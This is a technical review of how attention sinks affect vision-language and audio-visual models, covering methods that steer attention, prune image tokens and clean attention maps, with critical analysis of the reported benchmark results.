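The gate's input is the hidden state of the final input token, which by the middle layers contains information from both the image and the question. Its output is two positive numbers that add to one. In the next layer, the first number multiplies the keys of encoder-born sinks, and the second multiplies the keys of all other image tokens. Each gate has about 262,000 parameters. Choi and colleagues froze LLaVA-1.5-7B and trained a separate gate for each layer on 10,000 examples, using ordinary next-token prediction.

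The best single gate, at layer 10, raised accuracy by 0.7 points on MMStar and 2.1 on CVBench. Five gates together raised it by 1.6 and 3.1 points, though Choi and colleagues chose the layers for these gates using results on the same two benchmarks. Gains on other benchmarks were small. The layer 10 gate raised the score on OCRBench, which tests reading text, from 312 to 314 and lowered the MathVista score by 0.6 points.

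To check whether extra parameters alone would have the same effect, they trained a standard LoRA adapter with the same number of parameters at the same layer on the same data. It gained 0.7 points on MMStar but lost 5.3 on CVBench. The gate's design therefore matters for the spatial and counting questions in CVBench, but its gain on MMStar is no larger than the adapter's.

What the gate learned is unexpected for a method that treats sinks as useful. At layer 10, it typically multiplied the sinks' keys by these amounts:

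| Type of question | Factor for encoder-born sinks | Factor for other image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and spatial relations (CVBench) | About 0.05 | About 0.95 |
| Depth and distance (CVBench) | About 0.20 | About 0.80 |
| The six MMStar categories | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

In every category, the gate reduced the sinks' keys more than those of the other image tokens, so its best result came mostly from weakening the sinks by an amount that depended on the question. This method is closer to Kang and colleagues' approach than its stated motivation suggests.

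Like the sweep, the gate always alters the model, and its training starts with every image key halved. At layer 2 the gate stayed near this starting point, and accuracy rose by as much as 10 points on some types of question and fell by as much as 16 on others. Halving the image keys in one early layer can evidently have large effects without any adjustment of the sinks.

Halving is less likely to explain the gain at layer 10. When Choi and colleagues gave the gate an average over all input tokens instead of the final token, the benefit disappeared, with changes of −0.3 on MMStar and −0.1 on CVBench. So the gate seems to depend on information about the particular question. It depends less on which sinks it controls, since a version that separated decoder-born sinks from the other image tokens gained 1.1 points on MMStar and 1.8 on CVBench.

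### Rotating head outputs towards the sink

*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* proposes OutRo, a method that turns the outputs of attention heads towards the sink's value vector without changing attention weights or keys. Suho Yoo and colleagues base the method on their argument that this vector acts as a shared bias, since most tokens attend strongly to the sink and therefore receive some of the same vector.

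Let o be a head's output for one token and v the value vector of the sink that the absolute-activation rule finds, which in Qwen2.5-Omni is almost certainly the text sink. The method computes

$$
c=\cos(o,v),\qquad g=\tanh\!\left(\frac{\max(c,0)}{0.1}\right),
$$

$$
\hat o=o+\gamma g\,\frac{o\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v,\qquad o'=\lVert o\rVert\,\frac{\hat o}{\lVert\hat o\rVert}.
$$

It measures how closely the output already points towards the sink's value, strengthens that component, and restores the original length. The strength γ is 3 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.5 for video-SALMONN2+. At a strength of 3, the formula gives these results:

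| Cosine with the sink's value before | g | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Heads that already point slightly towards the sink therefore turn sharply. OutRo also lets the sink attend to the whole input at one early layer, ignoring the causal mask. This change added only a few tenths of a point in separate tests.

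Yoo and colleagues support their account by removing one attention head at a time and measuring the change on AVHBench. If all the heads that attend mostly to the sink were redundant, removing them should make little difference.

| Head | Attention on the sink | Change in score when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 3 | 0.76 | +1.36 |
| Layer 18, head 12 | 0.66 | +1.14 |
| Layer 11, head 6 | 0.70 | +0.70 |
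| Layer 14, head 12 | 0.75 | −1.76 |
| Layer 16, head 14 | 0.88 | −2.68 |
| Layer 24, head 10 | 0.78 | −3.91 |

High average attention to the sink is a poor reason to delete a head. Yoo and colleagues infer that the sink's value has a function beyond absorbing attention, but the ablation result can be explained without this. A head could send most tokens' attention to the sink and still do something important for a few tokens, like the head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. Deleting the head would remove that function too.

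The rotation may help by suppressing stray content in heads that are nearly idle. The cosine between a head's output and the sink's value rises with the attention that the head gives the sink, with a correlation of about 0.7, so the method mostly changes nearly idle heads. Their outputs are the sink's value plus traces of other content. When the cosine rises from 0.60 to 0.95, the part of the output at right angles to the sink's value shrinks from 0.80 of the output's total length to 0.32. This explanation fits the view that sinks are where idle heads put their attention at least as well as the view that sinks supply a useful signal.

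OutRo raised average accuracy on seven video benchmarks by 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, 0.4 for the 3B version and 0.3 for video-SALMONN2+-3B. The largest gain was 2.2 points, on AVHBench with the 7B model. When Yoo and colleagues tested rotation alone over five runs with random sampling, most changes were about as large as the variation between runs, but the 7B model's 0.9-point gain on AVHBench was about three times that variation.

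The test of other directions is more convincing. Yoo and colleagues used the same formula to rotate the 3B model's outputs towards the value of a random video, audio or text token. Accuracy fell on all four benchmarks. On DailyOmni it fell from 55.0% to between 44.5% and 46.6%, while rotation towards the sink gave 55.8%. So the sink's direction is special, although most of the difference comes from the harm that other directions do.

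OutRo also works on text alone. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 59.0% to 61.4% and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 76.0% to 77.6%. These gains are larger than most of its gains on video. They suggest that OutRo relies on a general property of the text sink and that its results are not evidence about what visual sinks contain.

### Strengthening chosen sinks against hallucination

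Jung and colleagues designed their decoding method for a type of error they found in audio-visual captions. In one clip that clearly shows zebras, the model mistakes a zebra's call for a dog's bark, so the caption describes the zebras and adds a dog barking in the background.

In a comparison of 70 correct and 70 hallucinated objects, the models attended more to cross-modal sinks than to unimodal sinks in every layer while naming the correct objects. For hallucinated objects, attention to unimodal sinks rose and sometimes exceeded attention to cross-modal sinks. This is a correlation, but it motivated an intervention called Adaptive Sink-Guided Decoding.

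For each new token, the method runs the model twice. The first pass is normal. In the second, it changes the raw attention value A of each sink:

$$
\tilde A_j=\begin{cases}A_j+0.6\,|A_j| & \text{if } j \text{ is a cross-modal sink}\\ A_j-0.6\,|A_j| & \text{if } j \text{ is a unimodal sink.}\end{cases}
$$

It then mixes the two predictions:

$$
\log\tilde P=\gamma_t\log P_{\text{changed}}+(1-\gamma_t)\log P_{\text{normal}} .
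$$

To set the weight γ_t, the method first divides the average attention on unimodal sinks by the sum of the averages for unimodal and cross-modal sinks. If these averages are 0.003 and 0.001, the result is 0.75. The method then adjusts and smooths the value over time, so the changed pass counts most when attention to unimodal sinks is high.

| Clips | Model | Captions with a hallucinated object (%) | Hallucinated share of objects mentioned (%) | F1 |
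|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 48.2 → 36.9 | 37.1 → 34.2 | 55.2 → 52.4 |
| Animals | video-SALMONN-o1-7B | 37.7 → 25.1 | 32.1 → 25.7 | 53.7 → 50.9 |
| VGGSound | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 30.7 → 29.7 | 20.7 → 21.7 | 58.7 → 55.8 |
| VGGSound | video-SALMONN-o1-7B | 30.6 → 21.1 | 22.4 → 18.4 | 53.4 → 50.1 |
| AudioSet | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 8.9 → 8.5 | 10.9 → 10.2 | 69.7 → 73.0 |
| AudioSet | video-SALMONN-o1-7B | 11.4 → 6.6 | 14.9 → 9.5 | 67.3 → 67.3 |

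F1 combines how accurately a caption names objects with how many of the objects in the image it mentions. It fell in four of the six comparisons, which suggests that the captions became less complete.

On animal clips, the share of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's captions with hallucinations fell from 48.2% to 36.9%, and the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 37.1% to 34.2%. If captions with hallucinations contain as many of them as before, these rates imply that the captions mention about 17% fewer objects altogether and about 13% fewer correct ones. Part of the fall in captions with hallucinations therefore probably comes from mentioning fewer objects, and the share of hallucinated objects is a better guide to the improvement in accuracy. That share fell more for video-SALMONN-o1, whose captions on AudioSet also became more accurate with no loss of F1.

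Jung and colleagues also adapted PAI, which increases attention to all video and audio tokens, and visual contrastive decoding, which compares predictions from the original input with those from a distorted copy. On the animal clips, both made Qwen2.5-Omni-7B hallucinate slightly more often, in about 51% of captions. Raising attention to video and audio indiscriminately was not enough to reduce hallucination. But neither comparison tests whether the division between cross-modal and unimodal sinks matters. Comparing it with a random division of the same tokens would.

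*Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes* (2025), by Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues, also proposes strengthening sinks to reduce hallucination, specifically visual sinks in the shallow layers of vision-language models. This is roughly the reverse of what Kang and colleagues recommend. Both approaches could help if sinks have different effects at different depths. Choi and colleagues' sweep weakly supports this, since increasing attention to sinks that originate in the encoder improved logical reasoning when applied in early layers but not in late ones. Security researchers have also used attention sinks to induce hallucinations.

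### What each method costs and gains

Yoo and colleagues timed several methods on Qwen2.5-Omni. Their baseline used FlashAttention, a fast implementation that never stores the full table of attention weights, so methods that edit those weights cannot use it.

| Method | Seconds per token | Relative to baseline | Memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with FlashAttention | 0.98 | 1.00 | 11.5 |
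| OutRo | 1.09 | 1.11 | 11.5 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 1.98 | 2.02 | 13.5 |
| Baseline with ordinary attention | 2.00 | 2.04 | 17.9 |
| Visual Attention Redistribution | 2.71 | 2.77 | 19.0 |

Most of the overhead of redistribution comes from giving up FlashAttention. The method itself adds about 36% over ordinary attention. An implementation that changed the weights inside FlashAttention might have much less overhead. Choi and colleagues' gate should add little overhead when the model runs, because it scales keys before the model computes attention, but it needs training. Jung and colleagues' method needs two passes for each token.

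In Kang and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, visual contrastive decoding improved scores more than redistribution did. It raised GQA from 62.0 to 66.2 and MME from 1,495.5 to 1,580.7, while redistribution alone reached 63.5 and 1,513.8. Using both gave 67.1 and 1,597.2, so redistribution still adds something, but most of the combined gain comes from contrastive decoding.

The table compares the main results. The gains come from different tests, so their sizes are only roughly comparable.

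| Method | Model | Main result | Most informative control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Attention Redistribution | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.6 points on average over nine benchmarks | Using all heads: scores of zero |
| Layer-wise gate at layer 10 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.7 points on MMStar, 2.1 on CVBench | Equal-sized adapter: 0.7 and −5.3 |
| OutRo | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.8 points on average over seven benchmarks | Other directions, in the 3B model: large losses |
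| Sink-guided decoding | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Hallucinated captions down 11.3 points, F1 down 2.8 | More attention to all video and audio: no benefit |

OutRo has the best case for general use because it takes little compute and works in several kinds of model, but its average gains are small. Sink-guided decoding has the largest effect on the error it targets, but it makes captions less complete. The evidence for the learned gate comes from one older model with low baseline scores. Redistribution helped newer models less than it helped LLaVA-1.5-7B.

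Redistribution may also transfer poorly to audio-visual models. Yoo and colleagues measured its speed on Qwen2.5-Omni but did not report its accuracy. The relative-activation rule flags many ordinary tokens in that model, including some that show the object in question, so redistribution could take 60% of the weight from tokens the model needs.

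## Pruning: whether sinks should be dropped, kept or used to choose other tokens

Most steering methods make a model slower. Pruning makes it faster by discarding image tokens that it can do without. There is a lot to discard, since one photograph gives LLaVA-1.5-7B 576 image tokens and its high-resolution successor LLaVA-NeXT about 2,880. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, estimate the operations in one layer of a language model as

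$$
4nd^2+2n^2d+2ndm ,
$$

where n is the number of tokens, d the hidden size and m the width of the feed-forward block. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, with d = 4,096 and m = 11,008. The table applies the formula to its image tokens, assuming that pruning happens after layer 2.

| Image tokens kept | Operations per later layer (billions) | Operations in all 32 layers (billions) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
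| 576 | 93.3 | 2,986 | – |
| 288 | 46.0 | 1,566 | 48% |
| 64 | 10.1 | 490 | 84% |
| 32 | 5.0 | 338 | 89% |

Pruning reduces compute almost in proportion to the number of tokens removed, because the squared term makes up only 3% of the compute at this length.

### Ranking image tokens by attention

Chen and colleagues' method, FastV, runs the first two layers normally and averages the attention each image token receives from all other tokens. It then drops the image tokens with the lowest averages from every later layer. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average score over four tests was 69.8 without pruning and 69.7 with half the image tokens dropped. The score fell to 67.1 with 75% dropped and to 55.2 with 90% dropped.

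Dropping 50% of the image tokens barely tests the ranking, because image tokens repeat one another so much that almost any half is enough. When Chen and colleagues dropped a random half instead, accuracy on the question-answering test A-OKVQA was 78.2%, compared with 78.4% for FastV. The choice of tokens matters when fewer are kept.

FastV uses layer 2 because image tokens receive much less attention after it, while the system prompt receives 85% of the total. The FastV paper suggests that a few "anchor" tokens gather information from the rest of the input in the early layers. But the system prompt comes before the image, so the causal mask prevents its tokens from gathering information from the image. The text sink, which forms at the same depth in this model, better explains the attention pattern. Visual sinks also appear at layer 2, so FastV ranks image tokens at about the point where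 attention becomes a poor guide to their content.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike*, found that FastV tends to keep visual sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B, including encoder-born ones. This supports the teams' measurements of high attention to encoder-born sinks in that model, at least in its early layers.

If a pruner keeps 32 tokens and four of them are sinks, an eighth of its budget goes to tokens it chose for a reason unrelated to the question. This share depends heavily on the budget. The last column is based on Choi and colleagues' count of about ten visual sinks per image in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

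| Tokens kept | Share taken by four sinks | Share taken by ten sinks |
|---|---|---|
| 288 | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| 128 | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| 64 | 6.3% | 15.6% |
| 32 | 12.5% | 31.3% |

The damage may be smaller than these shares suggest, because four sinks in a budget of 32 displace only the tokens ranked 29th to 32nd among the non-sink tokens.

Padding can cause a similar problem. Some models fill out a rectangular photograph with blank areas, and *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that sinks in these areas lead pruners to keep blank tokens. Setting the attention scores of padding to zero and correcting for the tendency to favour later tokens together improved six pruning methods.

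### Masking a sink, deleting it, and deleting the text sink

Blocking attention to a sink, as Kang and colleagues did, saves no computation, and other image tokens can still attend to it. Deleting the sink removes it from all later computation. The table compares both with an experiment by Chen and colleagues that deleted the text sink, though the three results come from different tests.

| Intervention in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Can other image tokens still use the visual sinks? | Result |
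|---|---|---|
| Block attention from text to visual sinks | Yes | Little change on POPE |
| Delete visual sinks from the input | No | Average of 52.8, against 52.7 before |
| Delete the first half of the system prompt | Yes | Caption score of 17.5, against 100.1 with FastV's usual pruning |

The middle row is from Fan and colleagues. The last experiment removed other words of the prompt as well as the text sink. For comparison, Chen and colleagues also applied FastV's ranking to the system prompt, and the caption score fell only to 89.2. That ranking would keep the text sink, because it receives the most attention. Losing the start of the prompt therefore does far more harm than losing other parts of it.

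Keeping the text sink is not enough either. Chen and colleagues also tried Xiao and colleagues' method, which keeps only the first few tokens and the most recent ones, and got a caption score of 13.2. The method probably fails because it leaves out most of the image.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, visual sinks are therefore much safer to delete than the text sink. Deleting them could do much more damage in Gemma-4, where Zhang and colleagues found that visual sinks act as a substitute for a text sink that the question tokens cannot attend to.

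### SinkPruner

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SinkPruner*, remove encoder-born sinks before ranking the other tokens. Their method needs no training and has four steps:

1. It takes the longest 1% of the vision encoder's patch vectors, which is six out of 576, and averages them into one token.
2. From the remaining patches, it keeps those with the most attention from the encoder's class token, an extra token that summarises the image.
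3. It adds an equal number of patches that differ from the ones already chosen.
4. At layers 2, 6 and 15 of the language model, it keeps the image tokens that receive the most attention from the text.

For the third step, the rule for choosing the next patch from the remaining set R, given the set S already chosen, is

$$
x^*=\arg\min_{x\in R}\;\max_{s\in S}\;\cos(x,s).
$$

The rule finds each patch's closest match in S and picks the patch whose closest match is least similar to it. In practice, the method adds 16 patches per step to save time.

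The stated budgets are averages over layers. With a budget of 64 tokens, 129 enter the language model and the three later cuts leave 110, 74 and 42, for an average of about 65 per layer. A method that cuts the image to 64 tokens before the language model needs about the same compute, but its early layers process half as many tokens.

The next table shows the percentage of LLaVA-1.5-7B's unpruned score that each method kept, averaged over eight benchmarks. VisionZip relies on attention inside the vision encoder.

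| Budget | SinkPruner | VisionZip | FastV | Closest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 98.0% | 96.9% | 83.2% | HoloV, 97.3% |
| 64 | 96.4% | 93.1% | 73.6% | ApET, 94.6% |
| 32 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 57.2% | VisPruner, 87.1% |

The 32-token averages are probably too low. SinkPruner's MME score at 32 tokens is 1,363, but the same configuration scored 1,631 in another of Li and colleagues' tests, where 1,334 of the points came from the perception half of the benchmark. They therefore seem to have divided a perception score by the full model's total. Using the total for both would raise SinkPruner's average to about 93%. The rivals' MME scores at 32 tokens look too low for the same reason.

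SinkPruner also led on average in other models:

| Model | Image tokens removed | SinkPruner | Closest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 89% | 96.2% | VisionZip, 94.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 89% | 94.2% | VisPruner, 92.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 94% | 92.2% | VisPruner, 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78% | 96.3% | VisionZip, 93.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89% | 91.8% | VisionZip, 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on video | 80% | 98.3% | DART, 96.8% |

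These leads do not show how much the treatment of sinks contributes, because SinkPruner differs from the other methods in several ways. Three versions of SinkPruner isolate that step. Judging by the scores, Li and colleagues seem to have run them on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a budget of 64.

| Treatment of the longest 1% | MME | MMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Let them compete with the other tokens | 1,705.6 | 59.9 |
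| Delete them | 1,737.0 | 60.2 |
| Average them into one token | 1,754.1 | 61.6 |

The order makes sense if sinks that form in the encoder hold a coarse summary that one token can carry as well as six. But the differences are small. In a separate test, moving one of the three pruning layers by one position changed the MME score by up to 35 points, so only the gap between the first and last rows stands out.

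Adding the same filter to VisionZip is a cleaner test, since nothing else changes. On MMBench, the filter raised VisionZip from 92.9% to 94.9% of the unpruned score with 64 tokens, and from 89.2% to 91.8% with 32. Removing sinks thus seems to add two or three percentage points when few tokens are kept, and it helps more as that number falls.

Li and colleagues also argue that their filter clears up attention inside the language model. Sinks made up 14.23% of the tokens in SparseVLM, an earlier pruner that ranks tokens by attention from the text, and 3.85% in SinkPruner. They also report that the entropy of attention from text to image, which is high when attention is spread evenly, fell from 6.36 to 4.85. This is weaker evidence, because entropy also falls when there are fewer tokens to spread attention over. If this test used the 64-token budget, going from 576 tokens to 129 would by itself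 lower the maximum entropy by ln(576/129), or 1.50, close to the reported fall of 1.51.

The rule lowers accuracy when small details matter. On LLaVA-NeXT with 320 tokens, SinkPruner scored 54.6 on TextVQA, compared with 57.6 for VisPruner and 61.4 for the full model. Li and colleagues suggest that patches containing small letters can also have long vectors, so the method averages some of them with background. The rule always selects 1% of the patches, whether or not that many are sinks.

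The speedup is smaller than the operation count implies. Removing 90% of the image tokens cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's time on POPE by a third, from 19 minutes 28 seconds to 12 minutes 59 seconds. VisionZip took 12 minutes 24 seconds but was less accurate.

### Keeping sinks, or ranking by what they pass on

Kim and colleagues tested the opposite policy by preventing pruning methods from dropping certain kinds of token. They kept half of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens, using FastV and two methods that do not rank tokens by attention. DART drops tokens that closely resemble a few reference tokens, and DivPrune keeps as varied a set as possible. The table shows the average change over ten benchmarks. "Generic tokens" are the large group that Fan and colleagues found to be nearly identical in every image.

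| Protected tokens | FastV | DART | DivPrune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-born sinks | 0.00% | 0.00% | −0.21% |
| Generic tokens | +0.09% | −0.10% | +0.93% |
| Tokens specific to the image | +1.14% | +1.26% | +1.25% |

Protecting sinks that form in the encoder left all ten FastV scores unchanged, most likely because FastV was already keeping them all. Only the DivPrune scores test whether keeping these sinks helps, and they show no benefit. The token budget is also too large to reveal much harm from keeping them, since ten sinks would fill only 3.5% of it.

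The gain from protecting generic tokens in DivPrune is harder to explain, because these tokens contain almost nothing about the particular image. Kim and colleagues suggest that removing many of them at once disturbs attention among the remaining tokens. Whatever the reason, a token's content alone is not enough to determine whether it can be dropped.

*CAPA* (Jha and Kim, 2026) ranks image tokens by their contribution, so it doesn't need to detect sinks. A token's contribution combines its attention weight with the length of the vector it passes on. Kang and colleagues used the same kind of measure for single heads, whereas *CAPA* combines all heads. Suppose a sink has an attention weight of 0.05 and passes on a vector of length 0.1, while a patch showing a cup has a weight of 0.01 and a vector of length 1. The sink ranks first by attention, but multiplying weight by length puts the cup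 patch first, at 0.010 against 0.005.

This helped LLaVA-1.5-7B most when pruning happened early:

| Pruning depth | TextVQA, FastV | TextVQA, CAPA | MM-Vet, FastV | MM-Vet, CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 42.6 | 46.7 | 24.7 | 28.8 |
| Transition | 47.1 | 48.4 | 27.0 | 28.0 |
| Late | 47.4 | 48.4 | 28.3 | 28.7 |

The unpruned scores were 48.6 and 28.9.

Jha and Kim also divide sinks into "probability dumps", which pass on little and are safe to prune, and "structural anchors", which pass on a lot. They report that removing the anchors makes the model's representations collapse. This is hard to reconcile with Fan and colleagues' finding that deleting all visual sinks from LLaVA-1.5-7B did no harm. In Qwen2.5-VL, the other model Jha and Kim examined, some anchors may not be sinks. Jha and Kim used the relative-activation rule at a threshold of 20, and that rule flags many ordinary tokens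 in Qwen2.5-Omni, which has a closely related language model. Ranking tokens by contribution does not require classifying them first.

### Letting the text sink choose

In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo and colleagues compared a sink's query with the keys of the audio and video tokens and kept the tokens with the highest scores. They tested this on AVHBench, apparently with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, whose unpruned score matches their baseline.

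| Audio and video tokens kept at layer 5 | Accuracy | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70.91 | 0.996 |
| 60% | 71.12 | 0.904 |
| 40% | 71.35 | 0.824 |
| 20% | 71.38 | 0.749 |
| 10% | 70.36 | 0.714 |

The 0.47-point gain from keeping 20% of the tokens is too small to mean much. Removing the other four fifths without losing accuracy is the more useful result, because random pruning at the same layer lowered accuracy. The choice of layer was critical, since at layer 3, where the sink first emerges, ranking tokens by the sink's query did worse than random pruning.

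Yoo and colleagues say the difference arises because enough context has accumulated by layer 5. But the sink comes before the audio and video, so unless the causal mask is relaxed in earlier layers, it gains no context from the clip, and its query is the same for every clip and question that follow the same prompt. The change between layers 3 and 5 is in the audio and video tokens. The method therefore measures how well each token's key matches a fixed direction, and it cannot favour the tokens relevant to a particular question. AVHBench's yes-or-no questions may not expose that weakness.

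### Choosing the layer

A pruner that selects tokens only once can only take account of sinks that have formed by that layer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a check for massive activations after layer 2 can find the visual sinks. In models built on Qwen3-8B, image tokens develop massive activations around block 16 of 36, so the same check after layer 2 would find none. Attention at layer 2 would also be unaffected by those later sinks, though it could still favour sinks formed in the vision encoder. Pruning later brings those sinks into the ranking but gives up much of the computational saving.

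Takezoe, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LearnPruner*, found that sinks distort attention in the vision encoder, but that text-to-image attention in the language model's middle layers is a good guide to which image tokens matter. Their method first removes redundant tokens after the encoder with a small trained module, then uses text-to-image attention in a middle layer to keep the tokens relevant to the question.

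In still later layers, a model may not need its audio and video tokens at all. Suharitdamrong and colleagues discarded all of them after layer 26 of 36 in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, then discarded the question tokens, except the answer options, after layer 29. Strong visual sinks appear only at layer 31 in this model, so the audio and video tokens were gone before any could form.

| Task | All tokens kept | Tokens discarded |
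|---|---|---|
| Recognising speech | 50.25% | 49.75% |
| Recognising visual events | 46.58% | 46.59% |
| Counting in the picture | 43.90% | 42.93% |
| Counting in speech | 26.39% | 26.04% |

No task lost as much as a point of accuracy, but late removal cut the time to process the input by only 9%, from 2,289 to 2,089 milliseconds. If work is measured by how many layers each audio or video token passes through, discarding all of these tokens after layer 26 leaves 72% of the work, while keeping a fifth of them from layer 5 onward leaves 31%. Doing both would leave 26%, so most of the saving comes from the early cut.

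Whether the late cut is safe also depends on the task. All these questions were multiple choice. Visual information in deep layers can still affect how a caption is worded, so a cut-off that is safe for choosing an answer could come too early for describing a scene.

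## Diagnosis: what an attention map shows with and without sinks

A visual sink can have the highest weight in an attention map even when the model takes its answer from another part of the image. Suppose a vision-language model correctly reads the phone number on a shop sign, but its attention map peaks on a patch of empty sky. If that patch is a sink, the peak is not evidence that the model guessed the number, and a program that enlarges the area around the peak will enlarge the sky instead of the sign.

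### The map before and after the key edit

V-star's boxes mark the object each question is about, so they can show how often an attention map points to the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the most-attended image token lay inside the box, before and after removing the sinks by editing the sink tokens' keys. The table gives averages over several layers.

| Model | Largest share of image attention on one token | Images where the top token is on the object |
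|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% → 4% | 0% → 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24% → 5% | 0% → 41% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34% → 5% | 0% → 72% |
| Pixtral-12B | 57% → 2% | 0% → 16% |
| InternVL3.5-2B (weak sinks) | 4% → 4% | 60% → 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (weak sinks) | 4% → 3% | 28% → 23% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 15% → 13% | 1% → 0% |

In the four full-attention models with sinks, the top token was never on the object before the edit, but it was in 16% to 72% of images afterwards. The object boxes cover 0.3% to 0.4% of the image tokens, so even 16% is at least 40 times the rate for a random choice. The object rose to the top because the sinks that had outranked it lost attention, while its own attention did not increase.

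The choice of layer also affects what the map shows. At its best layer, near the middle of the network, the raw map of Qwen3-VL-8B peaks on the object in 80% of images, but it never does in later layers, once the sinks dominate. Averaging over the later layers therefore hides information that a single middle layer would reveal. Choosing a layer doesn't help with Pixtral-12B, whose sink receives more attention than the object at every depth.

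Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler way to clean a map, setting every image token with more than 100 times an even share of attention to zero. In Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over the upper half of the layers, the top token was then on the object in 20% of images, compared with 45% after the key edit. One likely reason is that about three more tokens per image fall below the cut-off, at 10 to 100 times an even share, but have keys that match the text sink's just as closely. In InternVL3-8B, which has almost no sinks, deleting the highest values lowered the figure from 62% to 50%. There, 85% of the tokens above the cut-off were on the object, so high attention alone cannot distinguish a sink from the object the question is about.

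### Zooming in on the most-attended region

Zhang and colleagues used the cleaned map to let a model take a second look at part of the image while it reasons. Their method needs no training:

1. It runs the prompt once with the key edit and averages the attention maps of two layers near the middle of the network.
2. It finds the window with the most attention, using a window one third as wide and one third as high as the image.
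3. The unedited model starts to reason about the question. After at least 32 tokens, the method looks for a point where the entropy of the next-token prediction exceeds 1 nat, which is slightly less uncertain than an even choice among three words.
4. At the first such point, it cuts the window out of the original photograph and inserts it as a second image, followed by the words "Looking at this region again". The model then continues.

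Accuracy rose in 39 of the 40 combinations of ten models and four benchmarks, by 4.3 points on average over all 40. The benchmarks were V-star, two versions of HR-Bench, and MME-RealWorld-Lite, a broader set of 1,919 questions about high-resolution images.

To measure what cleaning contributes, they repeated the test with windows chosen from the raw map. This comparison covers 28 combinations and excludes Gemma-4, because the method never edits that model's keys. The average gain was 4.1 points with the cleaned map and 2.9 with the raw one, so most of the gain comes from zooming. The next table gives the results by model. The gains are averages over the four benchmarks, calculated here from the published results, and the first two columns cover only the V-star questions that triggered a zoom.

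| Model | Window contains the object, raw map | Window contains the object, cleaned map | Gain, raw map | Gain, cleaned map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22% | 90% | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 8% | 89% | −0.1 | 3.0 |
| Pixtral-12B | 13% | 38% | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 80% | 88% | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 81% | 81% | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 91% | 91% | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 82% | 76% | 3.1 | 2.4 |

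In the three models with the strongest sinks, the average gain from zooming was 0.8 points with the raw map and 3.5 with the cleaned one. In the other four, it was 4.5 points with either map. Cleaning therefore matters only in models with substantial sinks, where zooming achieves little without it. The window covers a ninth of the image, so a randomly placed one would contain the object about 11% of the time. The raw map did about as well as chance for Qwen3-VL-4B and Pixtral-12B.

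Placing the zoom window more accurately does not always improve answers. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the window missed the object in 78% of zooms with the raw map and 10% with the cleaned map. Yet on the 191 V-star questions, the cleaned map gained only seven correct answers and lost four. The model already receives V-star images at full resolution, so enlarging part of one adds no detail. On the 800 questions with the largest HR-Bench images, where the model initially receives about a third of the pixels, the cleaned map gained 41 correct answers and lost 22.

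The experiments don't establish whether the uncertainty trigger is useful. In six of the ten models, it fired on more than 90% of questions in every benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with zooming every time or at a random step. They also don't establish how much of the gain depends on what the window shows. With the raw map, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 2.1 points on V-star even though most of its windows missed the object. This gain amounts to only four questions and could be chance, but a second image might also have helped by prompting the model to reconsider, whatever it showed. Testing windows from random places would help separate these explanations.

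Gemma-4 models can produce a good attention map without an edit. The method reads two of their full-attention layers, where no image token dominates. With the 12B model, the window contained the object in 84% of zooms, though Zhang and colleagues had chosen the layers using 60 of the same V-star images.

### Filtering sinks by their activations

*Look Twice* (Morini, Sarto and colleagues, 2026) compares its crops with random ones. Its method is for questions that need outside knowledge as well as an image, so the model also receives text retrieved from Wikipedia. In a first pass, the method measures how strongly the words for the object in question attend to each image token, averaged over the middle half of the layers. It then filters out supposed sinks using the relative-activation score and draws a box around the remaining attention.

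If M is the filtered map, scaled to sum to one, the horizontal centre and spread of the box are

$$
c_x=\sum_{h,w} w\,M(h,w),\qquad
\sigma_x=\sqrt{\sum_{h,w}(w-c_x)^2\,M(h,w)},
$$

where h and w are a token's row and column. The box extends two spreads either side of the centre, and the method sets its height in the same way.

A single sink can make such a box much too wide. Suppose an image has 24 columns, with 30% of the attention on a sign in column 4 and 70% on a sink in column 20. The centre is then at column 15.2 and the spread is 7.3 columns, so the box covers the full width of the image. Without the sink, the box narrows to the sign.

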